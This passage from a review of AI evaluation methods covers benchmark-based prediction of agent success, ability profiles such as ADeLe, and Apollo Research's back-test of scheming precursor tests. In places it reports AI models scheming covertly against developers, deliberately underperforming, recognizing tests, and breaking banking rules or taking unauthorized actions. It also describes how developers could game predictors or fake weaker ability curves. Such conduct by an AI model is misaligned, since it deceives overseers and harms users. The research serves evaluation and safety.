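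Which explanation is right makes no difference to the errors on the 14 models, but it affects how well the questions will predict the scores of new ones. If the questions mostly identify a type of model, the prediction will be much too low for an excellent coding model that can't see images. A developer could also raise a model's predicted coding score by training it on visual puzzles, without improving its coding. Song and colleagues warn about such gaming and suggest keeping the questions secret or replacing them regularly. Questions that use the same skills as the agent test would be harder to game, because training on them would probably improve the agent as well.

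### Having an ability and using it

A total score on an agent test doesn't show where an agent went wrong. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) split agent work into seven operations and tried to predict how well models perform each one from their scores on ordinary benchmarks. They tested 15 models from eight developers on simulated banking tasks from τ²-Bench. In these tasks, an agent deals with a customer, looks up accounts and makes changes while following the bank's rules.

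Each model's ability profile had seven scores: understanding tasks, finding information in long texts, knowledge, combining information, reasoning, judging its own certainty, and following format instructions. The knowledge score came from MMLU-Pro. An AI system read 1,451 records of banking conversations and scored the model in each on seven operations: interpreting the goal, tracking the situation, planning, choosing actions, monitoring progress, recovering from errors, and knowing when to stop. It rated each requirement as failed, partly met or met, without seeing the model's name or whether the task had succeeded.

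Guo and colleagues predicted the operation scores with a penalized regression similar to Song and colleagues', but tested it on each developer's models after fitting it only to other developers' models. The regression predicted all seven operations better than guessing the average score of the models it was fitted to, with a held-out R-squared ranging from 0.15 for knowing when to stop to 0.44 for choosing actions. For the overall operation score, the R-squared was 0.37, and the average error was 4.5 points, compared with 5.9 for guessing the average.

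This result is weak and depends heavily on one model. MiniMax M3 had by far the lowest scores for understanding tasks and finding information, and the lowest overall operation score. Excluding it, with every prediction unchanged, reduces the figure from 0.37 to 0.13. A single weak model can widen the range of scores enough to make a predictor look useful. The rank correlations, which one extreme model affects less, were only 0.10 to 0.32 for the seven operations.

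The strength of the penalty also matters. Guo and colleagues used one value throughout, after comparing several on the same 15 models. Every fixed penalty they report between 5 and 30 gave an average error below 4.8 points, so the result doesn't depend on one particular value. But when they selected the penalty automatically, using only the training models, the average error rose to 8.0 points, worse than guessing the average. This shows that 15 models are barely enough to fit seven weights.

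The comparison between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 shows how much the profiles can miss:

| Score (0 to 100) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 91.0 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Finding information in long texts | 84.7 | 97.7 |
| Following format instructions | 77.1 | 63.4 |
| Choosing actions | 39.7 | 59.6 |
| Monitoring progress | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| Recovering from errors | 40.7 | 69.4 |
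| All operations, predicted | 68.5 | 66.5 |
| All operations, observed | 54.8 | 72.8 |

The two models were nearly equal on knowledge, and the ability profiles predicted that Gemini would score two points higher overall, but it scored 18 points lower. All three Claude models scored between five and eight points higher than predicted. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored within a point of what was predicted, so Google's models did not all fall short.

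Part of the problem may be the test of format instructions. Models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on all seven operations, especially recovery from errors. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 had the lowest scores for format instructions and the highest for recovery. Without the Claude models, the correlation with recovery weakened from −0.75 to −0.42. With so few models, the pattern may be a coincidence of what each company trains for, but a predictor that learned it would give a model a lower score for following format instructions well, even though that skill doesn't make it a worse agent.

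The gaps between predicted and observed scores are too consistent to be noise. Guo and colleagues divided the tasks into two sets with different scenarios and calculated every model's overall gap separately in each. The rankings of models by gap in the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, and the median correlation over 20 other ways of dividing the tasks was 0.76. Progress monitoring was about as stable. Recovery was much less stable, with a median of 0.20, probably because an agent can show it only after something has gone wrong. The 29-point difference in recovery between Gemini and Claude is therefore less certain than it looks.

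In a further experiment, three models continued from the same point in a conversation, with the same customer, accounts and tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules at least once in 6 of 18 situations, GLM-5.2 in 3 and Claude Fable 5 in 1. For example, Gemini permanently blocked a stolen card without the required identity check in all three attempts. It did the same in three more attempts after the researchers added an instruction to consider the requirements before acting. In another situation, Gemini correctly raised the cash limit on one account but then also raised it on an ineligible account.

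Guo and colleagues interpret such gaps as differences in how well models use abilities they have. They may be right, or careful action under rules may instead be a separate ability that none of the seven benchmarks measures. If the reminder about banking requirements had worked, it would have supported the first explanation, just as a one-sentence hint showed that agents had the relevant knowledge in the laboratory decisions. But the reminder was much more general than that hint, so its failure doesn't settle the question. Either way, an evaluator can't detect the problem from the benchmark scores alone.

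The operation scores predicted success much better than the ability profiles did. Guessing the average missed a model's banking score by 8.5 points. Predicting from the ability profile missed by 6.9 points, and adding the operation scores reduced the error to 4.6. But the operation scores come from the same conversations as the banking score, so using them is like predicting an exam grade from the marks for individual answers. They can help a developer find out what to fix, but they can't replace the agent test.

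The evidence is limited even for using the test questions to find what to fix. The researchers restored conversations at a chosen point, corrected or damaged one element, such as a plan or a tool name, and let the agent continue. In 12 of 17 groups of cases, the average effect on the final score was zero. One correction to a tool name turned a failure into a success, but repeating the same correction didn't.

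### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is smaller once each result has the same baseline:

| Study | What predicts the agent result | Models left out at a time | Average error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Whole benchmarks, taken before post-training | None | No predictions, mostly negative correlations | — |
| Song and colleagues | 100 questions chosen for each agent test | One model | 3.8 | about 7.5 |
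| Guo and colleagues, operations | Seven fixed ability scores | One developer's models | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Guo and colleagues, banking score | Seven fixed ability scores | One developer's models | 6.9 | 8.5 |

Song and colleagues roughly halved the error, and Guo and colleagues reduced it by about a fifth to a quarter. Post-training can't explain this difference, because both studies gave the short questions to finished models. Post-training probably helps explain why Qin and colleagues' correlations were even weaker.

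A likelier explanation is which models each study left out. Of Song and colleagues' 14 models, 11 had at least one sibling from the same developer, as with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the method predicted one of these models, its data usually included a sibling's agent score. Guo and colleagues left out the siblings too, and the differences they found were partly differences between developers. Repeating Song and colleagues' analysis with one developer left out at a time would show how much of their accuracy depends on siblings.

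The choice of questions probably also matters. For each agent test, Song and colleagues chose a separate set of questions on which the models' results still differed, while Guo and colleagues used the same seven scores for every prediction. Keeping abilities separate also has advantages, and ADeLe, a method that rates tasks and models on shared ability scales, does this more fully.

Neither study tested predictions for models much stronger than the ones it used. The prediction is a weighted sum of answers to 100 questions, so all models that give the best possible answer to every question get the same prediction, even if some are better at the agent tests. In a June 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 71.9 across the agent tests, five points above Claude Opus 4.6, the best of Song and colleagues' 14 models. The researchers recommend refitting the method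 regularly, which still requires running the full agent tests on some new models.

The predictions also apply only to one scaffold. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on individual coding tasks from the model, the scaffold, and features of the task, such as its test cases and the code that solves it. Because it treats the model and the scaffold as separate inputs, this approach is better suited to predicting how a model will perform in different scaffolds.

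Short questions are therefore most useful for comparing versions of one model during training, because the versions share a developer and small errors do little harm. They are least reliable for assessing a new developer's model or deciding whether a model is safe to release. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability scores did not indicate that it would block a customer's card without checking who was asking.

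For those decisions, a shorter agent test may be a better way to save money. Song and colleagues found that to predict equally well, random samples of agent tasks cost about 100 times as much as their questions, but carefully chosen tasks should do better than random ones. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* contains 82 agent tasks from 29 benchmarks, chosen from 6,627 candidates. Its makers report that the hard part was telling difficult tasks from broken ones, because when no leading agent can solve a task, its instructions often don't match its automatic check.

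## Predicting new tasks from a profile of separate abilities

Song and colleagues had to choose a separate set of 100 questions for each agent test, which required a dozen models' results on that test. An alternative is to rate every task by how much it demands of several separate abilities, measure each model on the same scales, and predict that a model will succeed if its abilities meet the task's demands. Predicting a measured model's success on a new task then requires only a rating of the task.

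*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), the best-known version of this approach. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

In a later defence of the method, the ADeLe Team objects to general factors and to single indices such as Epoch AI's. A statistical analysis of scores can detect an ability only if models differ in it, so it misses any ability that all current models have or that all of them lack. The results also depend on which models and benchmarks researchers include, so one analysis of language models found three factors and another found only one. The team instead defines the abilities in words beforehand and calculates each model's profile from that model's results alone.

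### How ADeLe rates tasks and models

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, one of which is the natural sciences, including biology. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

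Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with a written description and three examples for every level. Zhou and colleagues intended each level to be met by about a tenth as many people as the level below it. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each rating, it read one item and one scale's description, reasoned step by step and chose a level. The researchers then ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on all the items.

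To measure a model's knowledge of natural science at level 3, for example, the researchers take the items that demand level 3 on that scale and no more than level 3 on any other, and calculate the share the model gets right. They repeat this at each other level and fit a falling logistic curve to these shares. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B.

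Llama correctly answered 62% of the items used for that curve. If the test had included each level-5 item 500 times, Llama's average would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3, because its success rate at each level would have been the same. The number of hard items in a test therefore affects an ability estimate much less than it affects an average. The choice of items still affects the estimate somewhat, because two items at the same level can differ in their other, lower demands.

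### Two tasks and two models with the same average

In an invented example, two tasks and two models have ratings for biology knowledge and planning. (ADeLe itself has no planning scale.)

| | Biology knowledge | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: explain why a mutation disables an enzyme | 4 | 1 |
| Task 2: schedule six weeks of cell experiments on shared equipment | 2 | 3 |
| Model S | 5 | 2 |
| Model T | 4 | 3 |

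Suppose success depends only on the demand a model has most trouble meeting, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−2m)), where *m* is the model's ability minus that demand. Model S exceeds both demands of the first task by one level, so it succeeds 88% of the time. On the second task, it has far more biology knowledge than it needs but falls one level short on planning, so it succeeds 12% of the time. Model T just meets the harder demand of each task, so it succeeds 50% of the time on both.

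On a test with equal numbers of the two tasks, both models score 50%, and both have an average ability of 3.5. If nine-tenths of the test's tasks are like the first, model S scores 80% and model T still scores 50%. If a laboratory chose model S for scheduling because of its higher score, the model would fail about seven times in eight.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues make their main predictions with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, rather than by subtracting demands from abilities. They train a separate forest for each model. Each tree applies a series of checks to an item's ratings, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3, and the forest averages the trees' results to get a probability of success.

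They compared this with two predictors that used the item's text instead of its ratings. One was a random forest given the average of the text's word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what words mean. The other was a small Llama model they had trained further to predict success.

AUROC, the measure of accuracy, is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Perfect predictions score 1. A predictor that gives every item the model's average score gets 0.5, because it ranks all items equally.

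| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Further-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predicted results on familiar tasks no better than the Llama predictor did, but they were better on unfamiliar tasks. Their probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 11 or 12 for the other two methods.

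The strongest model, OpenAI's o1, was harder to predict. Its figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of very hard items. Because o1 answered 84% of the items correctly, the forest had few failures to learn from. It would have even fewer for today's much stronger models. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help build a newer version.

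A predictor that used only six of the 19 numbers did almost as well as one that used all 19, and for o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks it did slightly better (0.74). The six included logical reasoning, abstraction and knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics, but not knowledge of natural science. This is a further reason not to start with biology when there is time to measure only a few abilities. It doesn't show that biology knowledge is irrelevant, because one scale can stand in for another, as with the weights for ordinary benchmarks.

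Zhou and colleagues used only questions with short, checkable answers, and left out tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones. Their results are therefore good evidence that performance on some simple tests can predict performance on others, but much weaker evidence that it can predict performance on agent tasks.

### Profiles for workplace tasks

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary jobs in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They wrote new scales for abilities including planning and several kinds of memory, and had two AI models rate 19,535 items from 22 benchmarks. Many items needed the same combinations of abilities, which made those abilities hard to measure separately, so the researchers merged the scales into eight abilities. They then estimated profiles for six models from Google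 and OpenAI.

| Ability | Average estimate for the six models | Average success on items that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and meanings) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (particular events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
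| Instrumental reasoning (causes and uses of objects) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (tracking things out of view) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The success rates for semantic memory and action planning are within two points of each other because nearly every item needs both. The ability estimates differ greatly because they account for how success changes as each demand rises. Averaging the scores on items that need planning would not have revealed the weakness.

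The size of that difference is less certain than its direction. Prunty and colleagues warn that level 4 on one of their scales isn't necessarily as demanding as level 4 on another, so it is safer to compare models on the same scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an estimated 4.25 for action planning and the next-best model scored 2.37, whereas the models differed relatively little in knowledge and language. A knowledge quiz would therefore have missed much of the best model's advantage.

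Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees in six kinds of jobs which activities mattered most in their work and which abilities each activity needed. Planning, language and several kinds of memory received the most weight for nearly every activity. When the researchers combined these weights with the models' profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other models changed little.

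This favours a single index. If one model is better at most things and most jobs need a similar mix of abilities, one number will rank the models about as well as eight. A profile is more useful for deciding which tasks to give a particular model. But Prunty and colleagues asked employees how important each ability was, not how much of it a task demanded, so their suitability scores can't be converted into a chance of success. They also didn't compare the scores with how well the models did the work.

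### Predicting success on single coding tasks

*Agent psychometrics* compares its predictions with agents' results on four coding tests. It uses a form of item response theory in which the log-odds of success equal the model's ability plus the scaffold's ability minus the task's difficulty. For example, a model with an ability of 1.2 in a scaffold with an ability of 0.3 has a 27% chance of completing a task with a difficulty of 2.5. In a scaffold with an ability of 0.8, its chance rises to 38%.

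An AI model rates a task that no agent has tried on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and a regression combines the ratings into one estimate of the task's difficulty. The method describes tasks by several features but gives each model only one ability score, so it falls between a profile of separate abilities and a single index.

| What is new | Simple baseline | Prediction | Upper limit |
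|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pairings of a known model and a known scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| A whole benchmark: SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| A whole benchmark: GSO (making software faster) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The figures are again AUROC values. The baselines are average success rates, and the upper limit comes from fitting the same kind of formula to all the results, including the ones to be predicted. The method predicts new pairings almost as well as its formula allows. Its first guess about a new pairing was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks, so it can save money. On an unfamiliar benchmark, it clearly beats the baseline but falls far short of the upper limit, and the researchers recommend treating those predictions as a rough first estimate.

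The ratings also drew on each task's correct solution and its software tests. Without these, and without information about the existing code, the figure for new tasks in SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.85 to 0.79. Someone who gives an agent a real job usually doesn't have a solution in advance, so predictions about real jobs would probably be less accurate. The method also can't make predictions for a model or scaffold missing from its data.

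### Uneven success in real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, offers a rough test of whether separate abilities matter in practice. The company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Their overall success rate on tasks of two to four hours was 46%, which is a poor predictor of their success at either kind of work.

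Differences in task length are unlikely to explain the gap between the serving and monitoring tasks. In that report's October 2026 results, the success rate was 35% on tasks of four to eight hours and 46% on the shorter tasks. If each doubling in length lowered the log-odds of success by as much as this drop, the serving tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks to account for the whole gap. A time horizon would not reflect most of a difference like this.

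A profile could explain the difference, because monitoring a training run seems to depend mostly on reading logs and recognizing known problems, while serving code may need more planning across a large system. That would fit the strengths and weaknesses that Prunty and colleagues found. But such an explanation is easy to think of after seeing the results. A proper test would first rate the abilities each kind of work needs, then predict the success rates from the agents' profiles, and only then look at OpenAI's figures. The tasks would also have to be a fair sample, because researchers probably choose what to give an agent partly by what they expect it to do well.

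### Whether the ratings are sound

An obvious objection to ADeLe is that it relies on an AI model, GPT-4o, to rate the demands of questions used to test other AI models. Zhou and colleagues reply that GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with people's. Five people rated a sample of 900 items and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The researchers also point out that the ratings predict success, which arbitrary numbers couldn't do.

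However, all five people helped write the paper and knew what the scales were supposed to capture, so outsiders might agree less. Prunty and colleagues dropped two of their 18 scales because their two AI raters hardly agreed on them. One was for prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, which an agent presumably needs on any long task. Some of the abilities that matter most for agents may be hard to rate from the text of a short question.

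The scales also describe what a task demands of people, and a model may do the same task differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning but models often succeed by matching patterns. A random forest can partly correct for this because it learns from the model's own results which demands make the model more likely to fail, but it can't do so for kinds of task on which it has no results. Prunty and colleagues accept that only comparison with results from real work can show where ratings based on people are wrong.

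### Abilities without a scale

A profile can't reveal a weakness in an ability it doesn't measure. ADeLe covers only text, and its developers acknowledge that few of its items resemble agent work. They say that anyone can add scales without discarding the old ones, and they propose a second set of levels above 5 for harder tasks. But new scales would need new items, and good tests of long-term planning are much more expensive to build than quizzes.

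A model's performance depends on its tendencies, or propensities, as well as its abilities. Gemini failed to use an ability it had when it blocked a customer's card without an identity check, possibly because it tends to act too soon. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures such tendencies, and in *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an ADeLe co-author hopes to extend that method to them. This won't be straightforward, because more of a tendency isn't always better. A model can be too cautious or too reckless, so a rule that predicts success whenever the model has enough of a tendency wouldn't work.

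Zhou and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer could misuse the public scales. The developer could rate every test item on them and train a model to fail those above a chosen level. These failures would produce a smooth, believable curve for a weaker model, whereas random failures on easy questions might look suspicious.

### Demands that interact

The predictions for models S and T assumed that the weakest ability decides the result. If strengths could instead make up for weaknesses, averaging the model's margins over the two demands would be reasonable. Model S, with the same profile, would then have an 88% chance of scheduling the experiments successfully instead of 12%.

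Prunty and colleagues use a formula between these extremes, in which the weakest ability counts most but the others still help. It would give model S a 21% chance. They chose how much weight to put on the weakest ability by simulating 20 models with known abilities and checking how well their method recovered them. But the simulated models followed the same formula as their method, so the check couldn't show whether real models follow it. They leave that question to future work.

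Zhou and colleagues' random forest can learn from the results how demands combine, so it doesn't need a formula. But 18 scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations, and ADeLe has only 16,108 items. For a combination that is rare or absent in ADeLe, such as graduate-level biology with weeks of planning, the forest has to predict from items that share only some of the task's demands.

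## Early-warning tests for scheming and the later tests they were meant to predict

A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. Evaluators want a warning before models can scheme well, because a model with that ability might also hide it during testing. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models before their release, built precursor tests for scheming in May 2024 and published tests of scheming itself that December. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), one of the few checks of this kind, found that the precursor tests were mostly poor predictors of how models did on the later tests.

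In August 2024, Apollo Research judged from precursor tests that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, the model was good at answering questions about other people's beliefs but weak at reasoning about itself or others when it acted as an agent. Five weeks later, Apollo found that another OpenAI model, o1-preview, had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming.

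### Precursors, scheming tests and hints

The precursor tests measured reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what someone else knows. In one test of the first ability, a model has to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter keeps changing the word, so the model must notice that something is altering its output. In one test of the second, the model organizes a party without letting the user find out a secret. In the later scheming tests, a model has a goal and discovers that its developers or users want something else. Apollo Research recorded how often the model deceived them or worked against them.

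Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints the model received. Apollo Research ran 22 models as simple agents, 100 times on each test. With that many runs, chance variation in a single success rate is at most about five percentage points, so the small number of models and tests was a bigger limitation.

The difficulty levels worked roughly as intended. Models scored higher on the easy version than on the medium version in 75.9% of comparisons for the precursor tests and 55.3% for the scheming tests, and lower in only about 8% for each. Ties were much more common between the medium and hard versions because many models scored zero on both.

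### How well the precursors predicted scheming scores

Apollo Research compared both sets of scores with an index of general capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests, but only the first was statistically significant. If all 22 models had an index score, a correlation of 0.42 would have been statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the scheming correlation runs from about zero to 0.71. Scheming scores may therefore depend on general capability a good deal or hardly at all.

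If the precursor and scheming tests had only general capability in common, the expected correlation between them would be 0.816 × 0.412, or 0.34, which corresponds to an R-squared of only 0.11. Apollo Research describes its R-squared values as low, whether it predicted scheming scores from precursor scores at the same difficulty or at a different one. So the precursor tests may have added little to what a general benchmark would have shown.

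A developer who has to decide when to add safeguards needs a threshold more than a correlation. To back-test one, an analyst chooses a precursor score that would have triggered the warning and a scheming score that would have been worrying, then counts the mistakes. In this invented example, the thresholds are 0.3 for the precursor and 0.2 for scheming:

| Model | Precursor score | Scheming score | Result |
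|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | No warning needed or given |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | False alarm |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Correct warning |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Correct warning |

The warning misses model 2, one of the three worrying models. Lowering the precursor threshold to 0.2 would catch it, but the developer would know to do this only after seeing the scheming scores. Raising the scheming threshold to 0.4 would also remove the miss, but only because model 2 would no longer count as worrying.

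Apollo Research tried ten thresholds for each kind of test at each difficulty level, which makes 300 pairs of thresholds. Some pairs had few misses, but often for a trivial reason. For example, one pair set the scheming threshold at 0.85, which presumably few models reached, so there was little to miss. When the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold, many pairs had misses. Apollo Research judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

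Even a pair of tests with no misses would have been weak evidence. If ten models had crossed the scheming threshold and the precursor test had flagged all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The best of 300 pairs will also look better than it is, because it was selected for its results.

Apollo Research also expected models to score higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests, since a model should be able to do the parts of a task before the whole. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions but not of the hard ones. Apollo compared scores, however, not the dates when successive models first passed each test. Making a test easier raises its scores, so higher precursor scores don't show that the precursor ability appeared earlier.

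### Why the easy versions predicted better

Easy precursor tests predicted results on easy scheming tests better than medium or hard precursor tests predicted results on scheming tests of the same difficulty. Apollo Research attributes this to the design of the hard precursor tests, which often depended on one unexpected insight. In the filter task, a model without hints has to check whether something is changing its output. Such changes almost never happen in ordinary use, and even very capable models often didn't check and scored zero.

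Those zeros make strong and weak models look the same. Worse, a model that would reason well about itself once it noticed the filter appears to lack a necessary part of scheming. The easy version reveals the filter, so it comes closer to testing the reasoning. Evaluators who want a harder precursor test should therefore make the reasoning harder instead of hiding the filter.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

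The results of the scheming tests were also hard to predict. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A propensity is only a tendency, so a model could be able to scheme but seldom do it.

Apollo Research had meant to measure only capability, so it told models to pursue their goals no matter what, hoping this would override the models' own tendencies. Apollo acknowledges in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that the scores still reflect both capability and tendency. A model that schemes in 70% of runs isn't necessarily more capable of scheming than one that does so in 30%, though any score above zero shows that a model can scheme in these simple settings.

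Suppose a scheming score is the chance that a model can work out a scheme multiplied by the chance that it then chooses to carry it out. A model with a 90% chance of the first and a 20% chance of the second scores 18%, while a less able model with chances of 40% and 70% scores 28%. Even a perfect test of ability would rank the first model higher, although its scheming score is lower.

How often a model schemes seems to depend on more than its abilities. When given a weakly stated goal or none, the released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed about half as often as an earlier version, although the two presumably had similar abilities. With a strongly stated goal, the difference wasn't significant. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lower on the scheming tests than the older o1. More capable models schemed more on average, but the results varied greatly between tasks.

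Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separated ability from choice in agents that operate phones. They collected 700 moments at which the next tap could be harmful, such as approving a payment the user hadn't authorized, and recorded whether the agent acted safely, acted unsafely or did nothing useful. Three of their eight agents show how much the mixture can differ:

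| Agent | Ordinary phone tasks completed | Unsafe action | No useful action | Safe choice when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM seldom did harm, mostly because it seldom did anything relevant. Claude and MobileAgent were about equally good at ordinary tasks (Claude's score allowed for less accurate taps), yet MobileAgent chose unsafely far more often. Across the eight agents, the score on ordinary tasks correlated at 0.906 with acting at all and at 0.239 with choosing safely. With so few agents, the true value of the weaker correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive, so the contrast between Claude and MobileAgent is better evidence.

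The researchers also took away the screenshots that the agents rely on. The share of moments with no useful action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. The agents looked safer because they were less able. An evaluator who counted only harmful outcomes could easily mistake a weak agent for a careful one, and would get no warning of what might happen when the agent improved.

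One response is to measure tendencies separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* assumes that a model succeeds when its tendency lies within a suitable range:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here *θ* is the strength of the tendency, *l* and *u* are the ends of the range, *a* sets how sharply success falls outside it, and *A* makes the highest probability 1. One example offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, but a model that is too cautious takes the $10 and one that is too reckless takes the 1% chance.

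Adding measured tendencies to ability ratings raised the AUROC of predictions by only 0.019 on unfamiliar benchmarks and by almost nothing on familiar ones. These benchmarks used short questions, and the researchers expect tendencies to matter more for agents and long tasks, which would include scheming.

### Testing the ability of concern directly

Apollo Research presents its back-test as a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, on a small set of tests that could have been better. Other precursor tests might predict the later results more accurately. But the analysis also had the benefit of hindsight, since nobody in 2024 could have known which of the later tests would be easiest to predict.

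Its main advice is to try testing the ability of concern directly before building a precursor test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, offers some support. Of the tests it compared, AgentHarm had the strongest relation (0.72) to how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test are similar, since both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. General capability was a much less dependable predictor, since its correlation with safety was −0.45 among the original 21 models and 0.07 among 19 added later.

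But direct tests of scheming have become harder to interpret as models have learned to recognize them. In mid-2025 Apollo Research found that models said they were being tested, and acted on it, in fewer than 1% of cases. That September it found evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed and often recognized tests, and in May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognized them more often than any model it had seen. The forum post *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that no single scheming score is safe to report unless someone has read the records of what the model did. Models may be less likely to recognize a precursor test, because a task about keeping a party secret gives them less reason to suspect a safety test.

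Precursors are also hard to avoid when the target ability doesn't exist yet or would be too dangerous to test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests checking how well a substitute task predicts results on similar, harmless tasks before relying on it for a dangerous one. It gives a held-out R-squared above 0.25 as an example of an adequate result. This is a low bar for a high-stakes decision, since at 0.25 the typical prediction error is only about 13% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average.

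### Alerts at Google and OpenAI

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places an alert threshold slightly before each critical level of ability, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment. It also sets a lower level for stealth and situational awareness, two abilities a scheming model would need. A model that reaches that lower level gets regular risk assessments, even if nobody has caught it scheming.

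Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking and that Gemini 3 Pro still met it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of 13 newer ones from start to finish, and Google judged it below the critical level. It's too early to call these alerts successes or false alarms, because no later model had reached the critical level when the report was published.

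Google can move its alert thresholds, which will complicate any back-test. If it judges that a model is still far from the critical level, it may reset the alert. That is sensible for managing risk, but an analyst can't count misses fairly unless the threshold was fixed beforehand.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for hacking but not Critical. In August 2026, after early results for Astra and expert judgement, OpenAI could not rule out Critical, and it paused whatever internal work with the model didn't meet stricter security rules. The High ratings came first, but High and Critical are levels of the same ability, so the case is better evidence for frequent direct testing than for predicting one ability from another.

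### More favourable back-tests

Precursor tests have done better when the later test measured only ability. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built simple tests of qualities they expected long tasks to need, such as persistence and adaptability. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One of the simple tests took about ten steps, while many of the tests it correlated with took hundreds.

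These results are preliminary, and the predictions of SWE-bench scores had large error bars. Some of the 0.95 correlation may also reflect general capability. Comparing the adaptability test with an index of general capability would help show how much.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a stricter check, on small models during training. The researchers knew which internal mechanism came before a particular ability, and they fixed their prediction method before seeing the results. The ability appeared about 19% later in training than the mechanism, so if the mechanism appeared at step 10,000, the ability appeared at about step 11,900. In four evaluations, 39 of 40 predicted intervals contained the step at which the ability appeared. The researchers also built 33 cases in which the ability would never appear, and the method raised no false alarms, which puts the true false-alarm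 rate below about 9%.

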